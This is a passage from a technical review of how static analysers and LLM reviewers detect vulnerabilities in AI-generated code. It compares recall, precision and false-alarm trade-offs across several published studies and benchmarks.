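Checkmarx got better results when a language model supervised other security tools, with F1 scores of about 0.5 and in some cases above 0.7. Merging the model's findings with the tools' worked less well, which is consistent with the Java study, where the combined results also included every tool's mistakes.

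### Do CVEs make the tools look worse than they are?

Another objection is that CVEs leave out flaws that developers caught with their own analysers before release. This is plausible, since static analysers are common. Lipp and colleagues cite a survey of 168,214 open-source projects in which 77% used at least one, although many such tools check style or general quality rather than security.

The Wireshark results fit this explanation. Nobody had screened the injected bugs before the test, and the tools found them about three times as often as the existing ones. But the injected bugs were also simpler on average, which Delaitre and colleagues consider part of the reason. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require comparing screened and unscreened flaws of similar complexity.

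Earlier screening can't explain all the misses. Nobody had removed the easy flaws from the Juliet test suite, yet the three commercial tools missed between 41% and 75% of its C/C++ flaws, all of types their vendors claimed they could detect.

The objection means that recall on CVEs may underestimate how many vulnerabilities an output filter would catch. Code that a model has just written hasn't been checked, so it still contains whatever simple mistakes the model makes, and static analysers are best at finding simple mistakes. But if a model has learned to avoid the well-known dangerous patterns, the remaining flaws could be as hard to detect as those in released software.

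## Detection rates measured on model-written code

Tests don't show whether static analysers do better on model-written code than on released software. Measured recall on model-written code ranges from 4% to 94%, and both figures come from one study that ran the same two analysers on code from the same model and changed only the benchmark.

### CodeQL and Semgrep on 1,080 programs

Firouzi and Ghafari compared the alerts from CodeQL and Semgrep with their reviewers' labels for 1,080 GPT-4o programs, of which 39% were vulnerable. GPT-4o had criticised and revised each program before the scan, which may have removed some of the easiest flaws. The recall and precision in the table come from the paper. The other rows are calculated from those figures and the base rate, and are approximate because the published results are rounded.

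| | CodeQL | Semgrep | Alert from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 34% | 54% | 30% |
| Precision | 67% | 52% | 76% |
| Vulnerable programs flagged | 143 | 227 | 126 |
| Safe programs flagged | 71 | 210 | 40 |
| Vulnerable programs passed | 278 | 194 | 295 |
| Vulnerable share of passed programs | 32% | 30% | 32% |

Semgrep passed about the right number of programs, but as a filter it would have made 404 mistakes: 194 misses and 210 false alarms.

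Passing either tool was weak evidence that a program was safe. About 30% of the programs Semgrep passed and about 32% of those CodeQL passed were vulnerable, compared with 39% before filtering. The true figures could be higher, because the labels cover only the weakness each task targeted.

A filter that blocked everything CodeQL flagged would reject 20% of the programs, while one based on Semgrep would reject 40%. The CodeQL filter would still achieve most of Semgrep's reduction in the vulnerability rate, leaving the rate among accepted programs only two percentage points higher. Semgrep caught 84 more vulnerable programs than CodeQL but also raised 139 more false alarms.

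The tools also overlapped heavily. CodeQL caught only about 17 vulnerable programs that Semgrep missed. A filter that acted on an alert from either tool would have a recall of about 58%, four percentage points higher than Semgrep alone, but it would also raise about 31 more false alarms.

One of the paper's headline figures doesn't fit the others. Firouzi and Ghafari state that CodeQL matched the reviewers on 61% of the programs and Semgrep on 65%. But CodeQL's recall and precision imply that it correctly flagged about 143 programs and correctly passed about 588:

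(143 + 588) ÷ 1,080 ≈ 68%

The same calculation gives about 63% for Semgrep, which is closer to the stated figure. The recall and precision are also consistent with the share of programs that each tool passed, so the 61% is probably the mistake. A program that CodeQL flagged was about 1.7 times as likely to be vulnerable as one picked at random, but the 61% makes CodeQL look no better than a tool that never raised an alert.

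### The same two analysers on three benchmarks

Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on code that three models wrote for SecEvalPlus, BaxBench and RiskyPy, and compared the alerts with each benchmark's independent labels. They scored only the programs that worked. The table shows their results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

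| Benchmark | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Recall | Precision | Insecure share of passed programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 62% | 3% | 4% | 75% | 61% |
| BaxBench | 166 | 41% | 34% | 32% | 39% | 42% |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 45% | 90% | 94% | 48% | 27% |

Across all three models, recall was between 4.2% and 5.6% on SecEvalPlus and between 80% and 94% on RiskyPy. On BaxBench, it was 41.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B completed only 12 working BaxBench applications, too few to interpret.

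In each row of the table, recall is close to the share of all programs that the analysers flagged. A tool that flagged programs at random would produce the same pattern. The 94% recall on RiskyPy therefore mostly reflects that the analysers flagged nearly every program, as expected for tasks chosen because Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a solution to them. On SecEvalPlus the analysers flagged almost nothing, and many of the weaknesses there have no code pattern that a rule could match.

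The BaxBench result is the most damaging for the analysers, because a successful attack is strong evidence that a program is vulnerable. The published percentages are enough to rebuild the counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | 22 | 46 | 68 |
| Not exploited | 35 | 63 | 98 |
| Total | 57 | 109 | 166 |

The analysers flagged 57 of the 166 applications, and 22 of those were exploitable. A random selection of 57 would have included about 23 exploitable applications. Of the 109 applications that passed, 46 (42%) were exploitable, compared with 41% of all 166.

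The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. The true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 52%, and the top of that range would mean a lift of about 1.3. The real uncertainty is larger still, because the 166 applications come from three runs through the same 84 tasks. Qwen2.5-72B's alerts did have a small lift, with a precision of 68% at a base rate of 61%.

A single Semgrep rule probably explains much of the result. BaxBench requires each server to accept connections from outside its container, and the rule warns against the setting that allows this. Lunghi and colleagues identify it as the most frequent alert on the benchmark. When Semgrep checked DeepSeek's code line by line in another part of the study, the rule fired on 78 programs. That is almost as many as the 86 programs, including applications that didn't work, that the analysers flagged for any reason in the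 unguided runs.

A company could switch that rule off, which would remove many false alarms but probably also lower the measured recall. Lunghi and colleagues counted any alert on an exploitable program as a catch, so some of the 22 catches may be warnings about the server setting in applications that attackers could exploit through a different flaw.

RiskyPy is the only one of the three benchmarks on which programs that passed the analysers were clearly more likely to be secure. For the three models combined, 42% of the programs that passed were insecure, compared with 52% of all working programs. But only 77 of the 445 working programs passed, and a filter that rejected the other 83% would be of little use to most developers.

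The settings limit how far these results apply to other filters. Lunghi and colleagues used Semgrep's rules without tuning them, and they left out CodeQL because it is too slow to run after every line. They also ignored Bandit's low-confidence alerts, such as the one for `find_customer`.

### A larger test with similar results

Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, used 899 programming tasks, mostly in Python, that come with both functional and security tests. Most of the programs came from 11 open models and GPT-4.1-mini. Of the 38,774 programs that worked, 14,495 (37%) failed a security test.

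Four static analysers (Bandit, Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder) together raised an alert of the right type on 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones. These rates imply that about 43% of the flagged programs were insecure, a lift of roughly 1.1. About 37% of the programs that passed were also insecure, so filtering would have made almost no difference.

Some of the misses are poor evidence of how well the analysers work. Rahman and colleagues point out that certain security tests enforce a requirement that the task never mentions, such as a limit on the input. That requirement cannot be determined from the code, whether by a rule or by a person reading it.

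When fewer programs are insecure, an analyser with a fixed recall and false-alarm rate produces a larger share of false alerts. On 80 of the tasks, only 6% of the working programs from Claude Opus 5 were insecure. If the analysers had the same recall and false-alarm rate on that code, about 93% of their alerts would be wrong.

In 86% of the cases in the study where a working program was insecure, all the other working answers from the same model to the same task were insecure too. If the same holds for Firouzi and Ghafari's repeated answers, the margin of error on their figure for Semgrep's recall is closer to 15 percentage points than to 5.

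### Flaws in code that the analysers passed

Other researchers have looked for flaws by running the code or reasoning about it mathematically, then checked whether static analysers had flagged them. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, for example, an LLM-based system examined 654 Python samples that Bandit and Semgrep had passed, and confirmed or partly confirmed that 95 were exploitable.

*The Illusion of Safety* (2026) uses sanitizers to compare C++ programs written by Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models with programs written by people. Sanitizers are tools that detect errors while a program runs, such as access to memory outside the permitted area. They found errors in 9.3% of the model-written programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human-written ones.

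The static analysers' results did not reflect this difference. Cppcheck flagged between 33% and 46% of each model's programs and 45% of the human ones. Clang-tidy flagged between 28% and 34% of the models' programs and 59% of the human ones, so a tester who relied on it would have concluded that the models wrote safer code. These tools also report ordinary bugs and style problems, so many of the alerts may have had nothing to do with security. The comparison doesn't give a recall figure, but it shows that the number of alerts can be a poor guide to which code is safer.

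The most extreme result comes from Cobalt AI, a company with its own analyser to promote. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) ran their company's analyser on 250 programs written by five models. It looks for risky patterns and passes them to a solver, which searches for values that would make a calculation go wrong. The analyser reported proven flaws in 90 programs. Six other analysers, including CodeQL and Semgrep, missed 88 of these. They flagged the other two only because a risky text function set off an unrelated rule.

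Cobalt's tool selected the 90 cases, so it couldn't have missed any of them, and the 2% figure isn't the six analysers' recall on model-written code. Many of the cases involve one type of flaw, in which a program miscalculates how much memory it needs because a number grows too large. In the solver, the number could take any 32-bit value, so the proof shows that the calculation can fail, but not that an attacker can supply the number that makes it fail. Blain and Noiseux also ran seven selected findings as real programs, and six produced the expected failure. The evidence that the analysers have a serious blind spot is good, but it covers a narrow range of flaws.

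### A check in which CodeQL did well

In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways of adjusting a model's parameters so that it writes safer code, and used CodeQL to score the results. To check the scores, they inspected by hand 20 programs that CodeQL had flagged and 20 that it had passed. CodeQL had classified 37 of the 40 correctly, with one false alarm and two missed vulnerable programs, for a precision of 95% and a recall of 90.5%.

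The even split makes the recall look better than it would be on the full data. For the unmodified models, CodeQL passed about 70% of the programs on average. If 95% of the flagged programs and 10% of the passed ones were vulnerable, as in the sample, the recall would be:

(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 80%

The sample is also very small. Two of the 20 passed programs were vulnerable, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. The top of that range is close to the 32% in Firouzi and Ghafari's data.

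Even so, 80% is far above the 34% that Firouzi and Ghafari measured for the same analyser. Sun and colleagues used narrow tasks, which probably explains much of the gap. They gave each model the beginning of a program designed to elicit one particular weakness, then ran the CodeQL queries for that weakness. Earlier researchers had written 12 of the 41 queries for specific tasks in the set. They had also checked the queries by hand and reported two errors, which CodeQL's developers fixed.

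The prompts also supplied the surrounding declarations, and Sun and colleagues discarded any program that didn't compile, so CodeQL had complete code to analyze. The researchers also knew which kind of flaw to look for and had a query that fitted the task. An output filter has to scan whatever code the user asked for, often without the rest of the project, using rules that weren't written for that task.

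The models differ too, since Sun and colleagues used small ones (3 to 8 billion parameters), whose mistakes may be easier to recognise than those left in GPT-4o's revised code. The 40-program check reasonably supports using CodeQL to compare models on these tasks, as Sun and colleagues did. They describe the resulting scores as a proxy for security, not a guarantee of it.

### LLM reviewers on generated code

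The published figures for LLM reviewers vary almost as widely. Rahman and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to name the vulnerable lines in programs from a random sample of 148 of their tasks. They then compared several methods at the same false-alarm rate, the static analysers' 12%:

| Method | Insecure programs caught |
|---|---|
| Four static analysers | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, asked for a yes or no | 27% |
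| Rahman and colleagues' own method | 32% |
| Their method combined with the static analysers | 37% |

One method has a model review the code once for security and once for style. It measures how much less likely the model is to reproduce each part of the code unchanged under the security instruction than under the style instruction. This method did best, but its inventors designed the comparison.

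Surprisingly, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than a much smaller and older model, possibly because it returned a list of lines without a score. With the Qwen model, a tester can set a threshold on the probability of a "yes" to get the desired false-alarm rate. The tester can't do this with a list of lines, which makes it awkward to compare the models at a fixed rate. The tests that enforce unstated requirements also count against every reviewer.

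GPT-5.6 Sol did better when it only had to compare answers to the same task. When a model's answers included both secure and insecure working programs, the answer GPT-5.6 Sol rated safest was secure 68% of the time, compared with 53% for a random choice. Rahman and colleagues' method reached 77%, although the intervals for the two methods overlap. Most of the variation in security came from the task, not the model that wrote the code, so comparing answers to the same task removes a large source of error. A filter that examines a single program can't make this comparison.

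Two other studies report much higher recall. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, from the same project as *Secure Coding with AI*, describes a test on code from real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers ran static analysers on 2,315 snippets in C, C++ and C#, checked the alerts by hand, and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files. GPT-4.1 detected 46 of the 56 (82%), Claude Opus 4.1 45 (80%) and GPT-5 44 (79%).

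Blain and Noiseux gave each of their five models its own flawed programs to review, and the models identified 70 of 89 as vulnerable (79%). The results ranged from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large.

These percentages are hard to compare with the 21% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Every program in Blain and Noiseux's review had a reported flaw, and the ChatGPT figures count only known vulnerabilities. Neither recall figure comes with a false-alarm rate, and a reviewer that called every program vulnerable would have caught every flaw. The models in the ChatGPT study did raise false alarms on one file, reporting several types of vulnerability in a single harmless line that wrote a message to an error log.

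The choice of flaws also helped the reviewers. The ChatGPT study tested only vulnerabilities that a static analyser had found, so its result doesn't show whether the models catch flaws that scanners miss. Rahman and colleagues knew where a flaw was only if a static analyser had flagged it, so the same limit applies to another of their results, in which GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the vulnerable statement first in 70% of 398 insecure programs.

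The reviewers seem to be improving. In the ChatGPT study, detection and repair rates together rose from about 50% with GPT-4o in October 2024 to between 75% and 80% with the models tested in September 2025. Newer models may do even better on the same files.

### A vendor's test on complete applications

ProjectDiscovery, which sells an LLM-based security tool called Neo, tested it on three web applications that coding agents had built for the purpose. The applications handle banking, insurance claims and medical records, and range from about 4,500 to 12,400 lines of code. *Inside the benchmark*, by Chaddha and Cao, compares Neo with Claude Code, Snyk's static analyser, and Invicti, a scanner that tests running websites. Company staff reviewed every finding and confirmed 74 distinct vulnerabilities.

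| Tool | Confirmed vulnerabilities found | Share of the 74 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo | 66 | 89% | 5 |
| Claude Code | 41 | 55% | 24 |
| Invicti | 10 | 14% | 10 |
| Snyk | 0 | 0% | 5 |

The total of 74 counts only vulnerabilities that at least one of the four tools found, so the percentages are higher than true recall. Neo was the only tool to find 24 of them. Of the other 50, Neo found 42 and Claude Code found 41, so almost the whole difference between the two LLM-based tools comes from vulnerabilities that only Neo reported and that its vendor's staff confirmed.

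Those 24 findings may well be real. Neo could attack the running applications, whereas Claude Code only read the code. In one case, Neo requested a refund far larger than the disputed payment, and the account balance rose by that amount. Being able to attack the applications also helped Neo discard false alarms. But four of Neo's findings came from follow-up testing after ProjectDiscovery published its first results. Also, an output filter that scans code before deployment usually has no running application to attack.

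Measured detection rates depend heavily on who supplies the reference findings. Snyk's analyser found none of the 74 vulnerabilities on ProjectDiscovery's list, but Snyk's own staff used that analyser's findings as the reference when they tested Claude. ProjectDiscovery has published its applications and list of vulnerabilities, so other researchers can check the labels and look for flaws that all four tools missed.

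## Which kinds of vulnerability are caught and which are missed

A filter can catch nearly every SQL injection flaw and still fail to flag any missing permission checks. Its overall recall is the share of all flaws in the test that it catches, so the figure depends on how many of each type the tester included.

### How the mix of flaws changes recall

Suppose that an invented filter catches 90% of SQL injection flaws, 50% of weak password hashing and no missing permission checks. Two testers each build a set of 100 vulnerable programs with one flaw per program:

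| Type of flaw | Caught in test set A | Caught in test set B |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 63 of 70 | 9 of 10 |
| Weak password hashing | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Missing permission check | 0 of 10 | 0 of 70 |
| Overall recall | 73% | 19% |

The filter performs equally well on each type in both tests. Its overall recall is the sum, over all types, of:

share of the test's flaws that are of this type × recall on this type

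A second filter that caught half of the vulnerabilities of every type would have a recall of 50% on both sets. That is lower than the first filter's recall on set A and much higher than its recall on set B.

The people who design a test usually choose its mix of vulnerabilities. Firouzi and Ghafari, for example, kept only tasks that target one of MITRE's 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, so their recall figures apply only to those weaknesses.

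The most useful mix of vulnerabilities for testing an output filter is the one that models produce in everyday use, and this changes as models improve. In Veracode's data, models already avoid SQL injection far more often than cross-site scripting. Endor Labs' *SAST for AI-Generated Code* (2026) predicts that better prompts will make simple injection flaws scarce and leave mostly logic errors. The prediction is plausible, although Endor Labs sells an LLM-based analyser that it promotes for catching those errors. If it is right, the flaws in model-written code will look less like set A and more like set B, and the recall of a filter with fixed rules will fall.

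If a tester publishes recall for each type of vulnerability, buyers can weight the results by how common each type is in their own code. Measuring recall for each type takes many test cases. In *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 320 known vulnerabilities in programs written in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. These covered 84 types, an average of fewer than four vulnerabilities per type. If a tool missed all four examples of a type, its true recall on that type could still plausibly be as high as about 50%.

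### Three causes of a miss

A filter may miss a flaw because it has no rule for that type, because its rule doesn't fit the particular program, or because recognising the flaw requires knowing what the program is supposed to allow.

*Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2024) describes a test on 17 CWEs in which CodeQL found nothing for six. CodeQL had no rule for two of the six, or for their parent or child types, but it nominally covered the other four. A score of zero can therefore mean either that a rule is missing or that it is ineffective.

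An LLM reviewer has no fixed list of rules, but its prompt can limit it in the same way. Morkonda and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to check whether generated code contained any of six named CWEs. A reviewer that follows this prompt won't report other types, even ones it could detect.

Missing rules are the easiest of these problems to fix. Bennett, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Semgrep*, ran four static analysers on production code with known vulnerabilities. Each tool found between 11% and 27% of the vulnerabilities, and together they found 39%. The researchers then wrote new Semgrep rules for vulnerable patterns that the existing rules didn't cover, which raised Semgrep's detection rate from about 16% to 45%. The gain on unfamiliar code would probably be smaller, since the new rules came from studying vulnerabilities that the tools had missed.

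In the Java study by Li and colleagues, the tools missed vulnerabilities mainly because their rules didn't fit the program. For nearly every CVE that all the tools missed, at least one tool had a rule. Missing rules matter much more in Rust, where the tools are less mature. Zhang and colleagues attribute about 42% of the misses by six tools to vulnerability types that the tools' rules don't cover, another 42% to failures in the analysis, and 16% to Rust features that the tools don't support. In the last two groups, the tool has a relevant rule but can't apply it properly to the program.

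The rules themselves can also be wrong. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) traced 350 past issues in three analysers to seven root causes. Some issues came from badly designed rules, and others from code that did not implement a sound rule as designed.

An ineffective rule can be hard to spot if another rule happens to flag the same program. Tang and colleagues give an example from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers. CodeQL flagged a check for numeric overflow, but the recorded flaw was that HAProxy accepted an empty header where it expected the length of a message. The developers fixed this without touching the overflow check, and the alert remained. The study still counted the vulnerability as caught, because its scoring rule accepted any security alert in the files that the fix changed. Such coincidences seem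 to be common. Tang and colleagues examined the alerts in detail for the cases where a tool's score on a project had dropped most over time, and only 6 of 39 CodeQL alerts touched a line that the fix had changed.

Some flaws depend on what the program should allow. Suppose a web page takes a number from the user and displays the database record with that number. If the records are products in a shop, the page is fine. If they are customers' invoices, the page needs to check that the invoice belongs to the person asking for it. The code could be identical in both cases apart from a few names, so a general rule that flagged one would also flag the other. Endor Labs describes a similar case, in which a scan finds nothing wrong with code that lets any logged-in user read everyone else's records.

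The invoice flaw resembles CWE-566, one of the two types for which CodeQL had no rule in the 17-CWE test. SpotBugs, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't find any examples of it either. The two language models are from 2024, and newer reviewers may do better, especially if they can read the whole project and infer who should see what. A company can also write its own rule, for example that every function that reads an invoice must first call a particular permission check. A static analyser can enforce that rule because the company has specified what the program should allow.

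### Exploitable code that two analysers passed

The most detailed evidence on which types of vulnerability get past static analysers comes from *Beyond Static Guarantees*, by Pourleyli and colleagues. They collected 1,355 Python samples from three public datasets: 810 from RedCode, which contains adversarial scenarios for testing coding agents; 424 from CyberNative, which contains vulnerable code written by language models; and 121 from SecurityEval.

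The researchers ran Bandit and Semgrep on every sample and counted alerts of any severity. The analysers flagged 701 samples and passed 654. A language model, GPT-5.4-nano, then read each passed sample five times and listed any CWEs the code might contain. The researchers kept only the CWEs listed in at least three of the five runs, which left 394 suspected flaws in 235 files.

The same model then tried to demonstrate each suspected flaw by running the code in an isolated environment. A flaw counted as confirmed if at least three of five attempts produced evidence of it. The model confirmed 120 flaws and partly confirmed 20. It failed to trigger 208, and the other 46 were inconclusive. The 120 confirmed flaws were in 83 files, or 12.7% of the 654 that had passed both analysers.

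The table shows the five types with the most confirmed flaws:

| Type | Suspected | Confirmed | Did either analyser report this type in any sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion (CWE-400) | 49 | 27 | Yes |
| Weak random number generator (CWE-338) | 15 | 15 | No |
| Insufficiently random values (CWE-330) | 14 | 14 | Yes |
| Weak password hashing (CWE-916) | 14 | 9 | No |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 35 | 7 | Yes |

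Three other types with six confirmed flaws each, including missing permission checks (CWE-862), also produced no alerts in any of the 1,355 samples. Together with CWE-338 and CWE-916, they account for 42 of the 120 confirmed flaws (35%). Another 48 (40%) belong to the three types in the table that Bandit reported in other samples, so a relevant rule existed but didn't catch these flaws.

The numbers make the boundary between these two groups look clearer than it is. CWE-338 is a narrower type within CWE-330, which Bandit did report elsewhere, so Bandit may have had a rule for weak random number generators under the broader label. If so, some of the 15 misses happened because an existing rule didn't match the code, rather than because Bandit had no rule.

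Pourleyli and colleagues didn't test the 701 flagged samples, so the 12.7% is not the analysers' miss rate, and recall can't be calculated from the results. Nor is it the share of passed code that is vulnerable, because they tested only the files that the model had marked as suspicious, and the other 419 may contain flaws too.

The researchers themselves caution that the overall result mostly describes one adversarial dataset, RedCode, which supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws (88%). The model confirmed 34% of the possible flaws it flagged in RedCode and 29% in CyberNative, but only 2 of 37 (5%) in SecurityEval, the only one of the three datasets made up of hand-curated programming tasks. The rate for code that models write in response to ordinary requests could be much lower.

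A further weakness is that the same model both flagged flaws and confirmed them, so it may repeat its own mistakes, and no human expert checked the results. Pourleyli and colleagues point to the two types of weak randomness, for which the model confirmed every flaw it had flagged. To confirm a flaw of this kind, the model often only had to show that the program used an ordinary random number generator instead of a cryptographic one, which it had already identified when reading the code. That doesn't show that an attacker could gain anything by predicting the numbers.

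The confirmed flaws also tend to be of less serious types. Resource exhaustion and weak randomness are relatively easy to demonstrate, and in many settings they do less damage than code injection (CWE-94). The model flagged possible cases of code injection, but none were confirmed.

### Three tools on the same C and C++ code

Running several tools on the same generated code compares their coverage more directly. For *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) wrote 84 programming prompts based on MITRE's lists of weaknesses in C and C++. They gave each prompt to ten models twice, once with a plain system prompt and once with a system prompt that told the model it was good at writing secure code. They scanned the roughly 1,600 resulting files with CodeQL, Snyk Code and *CodeShield*.

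CodeQL reported 38 different CWEs, Snyk Code 13 and *CodeShield* 3. CodeQL shared three CWEs with Snyk Code and two with *CodeShield*, and no CWE appeared in all three tools' results. *CodeShield*'s low count is unsurprising, since it had only 23 rules for these languages.

The tools also gave different results for which models wrote risky code. Snyk Code reported nothing in the code from Gemini 1.5 Pro, but CodeQL flagged 34% of the files that model wrote with the plain system prompt, the highest share among the ten models. The true gap may be larger, because CodeQL could analyse only files that compiled, and Gemini was among the models with the most files that didn't.

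Most of CodeQL's alerts on Gemini's code were for ignoring a function's return value, which often indicates whether the function succeeded. Ignoring it can be dangerous or harmless, depending on the function, so the disagreement may partly reflect different criteria for raising an alert. Without ground truth, the comparison can't show which tool was more accurate.

The lack of overlap is also weaker evidence than it looks. *CodeShield* most often reported CWE-119, a broad category for memory access outside the permitted area. Snyk Code most often reported CWE-122, a specific kind of overflow within that category. Both tools could therefore have flagged the same line and still had no CWE in common. Comparing the locations of the alerts would show whether this happened.

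### CodeGuru and CodeQL

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) compared CodeQL with CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyser, on code that four models wrote for Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark. The tools flagged similar shares of the code. For Claude Sonnet 4, CodeQL flagged 6.1% and CodeGuru 5.9%. The largest gap was for a Qwen model, at 3.2% and 5.2% respectively. The paper's main results also use CodeGuru on CyberSecEval but report insecure shares of 28% to 36% for the same models, so it isn't clear exactly what the lower percentages count.

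CodeQL and CodeGuru had similar totals but raised very different alerts. CodeQL's most common alert was for unused variables (CWE-563), which are usually a code quality issue. CodeGuru's most common alerts were for weak cryptography, commands built from untrusted text, and resources left open. CodeGuru reported 11 of the 25 CWEs that MITRE lists as most dangerous, and CodeQL reported 4.

Liu and colleagues conclude that Amazon CodeGuru finds more critical vulnerabilities. They had already chosen it to grade their own model's code during training, and an Amazon competition funded the work. They support the conclusion with a few debatable examples instead of a labelled test set.

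In one example, a function makes sure that only one copy of a program runs at a time by opening a file and locking it. CodeGuru flagged the function for not closing the file, and Liu and colleagues count this as a dangerous flaw that CodeQL missed. But the function has to keep the file open to hold the lock. The alert is still partly right, because the function also leaves the file open when another copy already holds the lock. CodeQL raised a false alarm that the variable keeping the file open was unused.

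In the other example, CodeGuru warned about SHA-1, an outdated hash function, and CodeQL didn't, although it had reported the same CWE in other programs. The prompt had asked for SHA-1 to build a lookup key. Whether using SHA-1 here is a vulnerability depends on what the key protects, which the code doesn't show.

### Why the number of CWEs isn't recall

Both comparisons count the different CWEs that a tool reports, but a longer list doesn't necessarily mean better detection. In a hypothetical test with 100 flaws, ten of each of ten types, a tool that catches one flaw of every type finds 10 flaws. A tool that catches every flaw of only three types finds 30.

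| | Types reported | Flaws caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool with broad coverage | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Tool with narrow coverage | 3 | 30 | 30% |

A real count can be even more misleading, because a vulnerability type is counted even if every alert for it is a false alarm. Neither study checked more than a few alerts by hand.

One alert can also add several CWEs to the list. In Shahid and colleagues' results, CodeQL's counts for four CWEs about file paths match each other for every model and both system prompts, which suggests that a single rule is tagged with all four. CodeGuru reported CWE-77 and CWE-78 equally often, at 46 times each, and the training material in *PurpCode* lists both under one rule for command injection. Both are on MITRE's list, so this rule probably accounts for two of CodeGuru's 11 dangerous types.

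In Rust, as in Java, a tool's documented list of vulnerability types is a poor guide to its recall. Of the six tools that Zhang and colleagues tested, Rudra covers the most types (18) but found only 19 of the 320 vulnerabilities. Buyers can still use such a list to rule tools out. For example, a company mainly worried about missing permission checks can reject a static analyser that has no rule for them, however high its recall on other types.

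## False alarms and how people and models respond to them

A company can make a filter catch more vulnerabilities by adding rules or by acting on less severe alerts, but both changes usually make it flag more safe programs. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), an article by Facebook engineers, describes the same trade-off, in which silencing doubtful alerts reduces false alarms but also hides some real bugs.

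### Choosing a threshold

Suppose that the invented filter has three settings. The standard setting is the one from the earlier examples. The strict setting acts only on the most severe alerts, and the broad setting acts on all of them. The last two columns show how many vulnerable and safe programs each setting flags out of 1,000:

| Setting | Recall | False-alarm rate | Base rate of 40% | Base rate of 4% |
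|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 2% | 120 vulnerable, 12 safe | 12 vulnerable, 19 safe |
| Standard | 50% | 10% | 200 vulnerable, 60 safe | 20 vulnerable, 96 safe |
| Broad | 75% | 40% | 300 vulnerable, 240 safe | 30 vulnerable, 384 safe |

When 40% of programs are vulnerable, moving from the standard to the broad setting adds 1.8 false alarms for each extra vulnerable program caught. When 4% are vulnerable, it adds about 29. The move is only worthwhile if missing a vulnerability does more harm than that many false alarms. A company that switches to a safer model may therefore need a setting that flags fewer programs, even though the filter hasn't changed.

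If a filter blocks code, a false alarm takes a working program away from the user, whereas if it only warns, somebody loses the time it takes to check the alert. But a warning filter's correct alerts are useful only if somebody acts on them. If developers acted on 80% of the correct alerts from the strict setting and only 20% of those from the broad one, then at a base rate of 4% they would fix about ten vulnerable programs with the strict setting and six with the broad one.

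According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), Google allows no "effective false positives" from a check that can stop code from compiling, and up to 10% from a check that comments during code review. An alert is an effective false positive if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, even if the bug is real. A mistaken alert that leads the developer to improve the code doesn't count.

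In Firouzi and Ghafari's study of GPT-4o's code, about a third of the programs that CodeQL flagged were safe, as were almost half of those that Semgrep flagged. Google's measure depends on how developers respond, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but both tools seem well above the 10% limit.

Better rules can reduce false alarms with less loss of recall than a stricter threshold. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java* (2026) ran CodeQL on 167 CVEs and refined the ten queries that produced the most false alarms. The refined queries removed 409 of the 500 reviewed false alarms and kept 7 of 8 correct alerts. With only eight correct alerts, the true share kept could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 98%, so the loss of recall is much less certain than the reduction in false alarms.

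### Why developers ignore alerts

False alarms are only one of the reasons developers give for not using static analysers. Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them from one large company, for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). All 20 thought the tools were beneficial, but 19 complained that the results didn't explain well enough what was wrong, why it mattered or how to fix it. Seventeen had trouble customising the tools, and 15 said the tools fitted poorly into their work.

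Fourteen of the developers interviewed complained about the tools' output, including false alarms and very long lists of warnings. Some said these would bother them less if the tools presented their results better. The interviews were mostly about general bug-finding tools. LLM reviewers can now explain their findings in plain language, which might address the most common complaint, but a convincing explanation of a false alarm could also waste more of a developer's time.

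Google's engineers tried three times to make FindBugs, an analyser for Java, part of developers' everyday work. In 2006, they ran it every night and listed the results on a dashboard that few people used. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on its warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%, because many of the real bugs weren't important enough to fix. In the third attempt, FindBugs posted warnings during code review. Google ended this in 2011, partly because false alarms had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

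Google's later system also shows alerts during code review, but it lets developers click "Not useful" and reviewers click "Please fix". If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for an analyser rises above 10%, the team disables the analyser until its authors improve it. In January 2018, the system received more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks and about 250 "Not useful" clicks a day.

Developers sometimes click "Not useful" on a correct alert. About once a week, a developer reported that one check had miscounted the inputs to a text-formatting function. The check was right every time, but the developers hadn't realised that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The team rewrote the message to explain this, and the complaints stopped.

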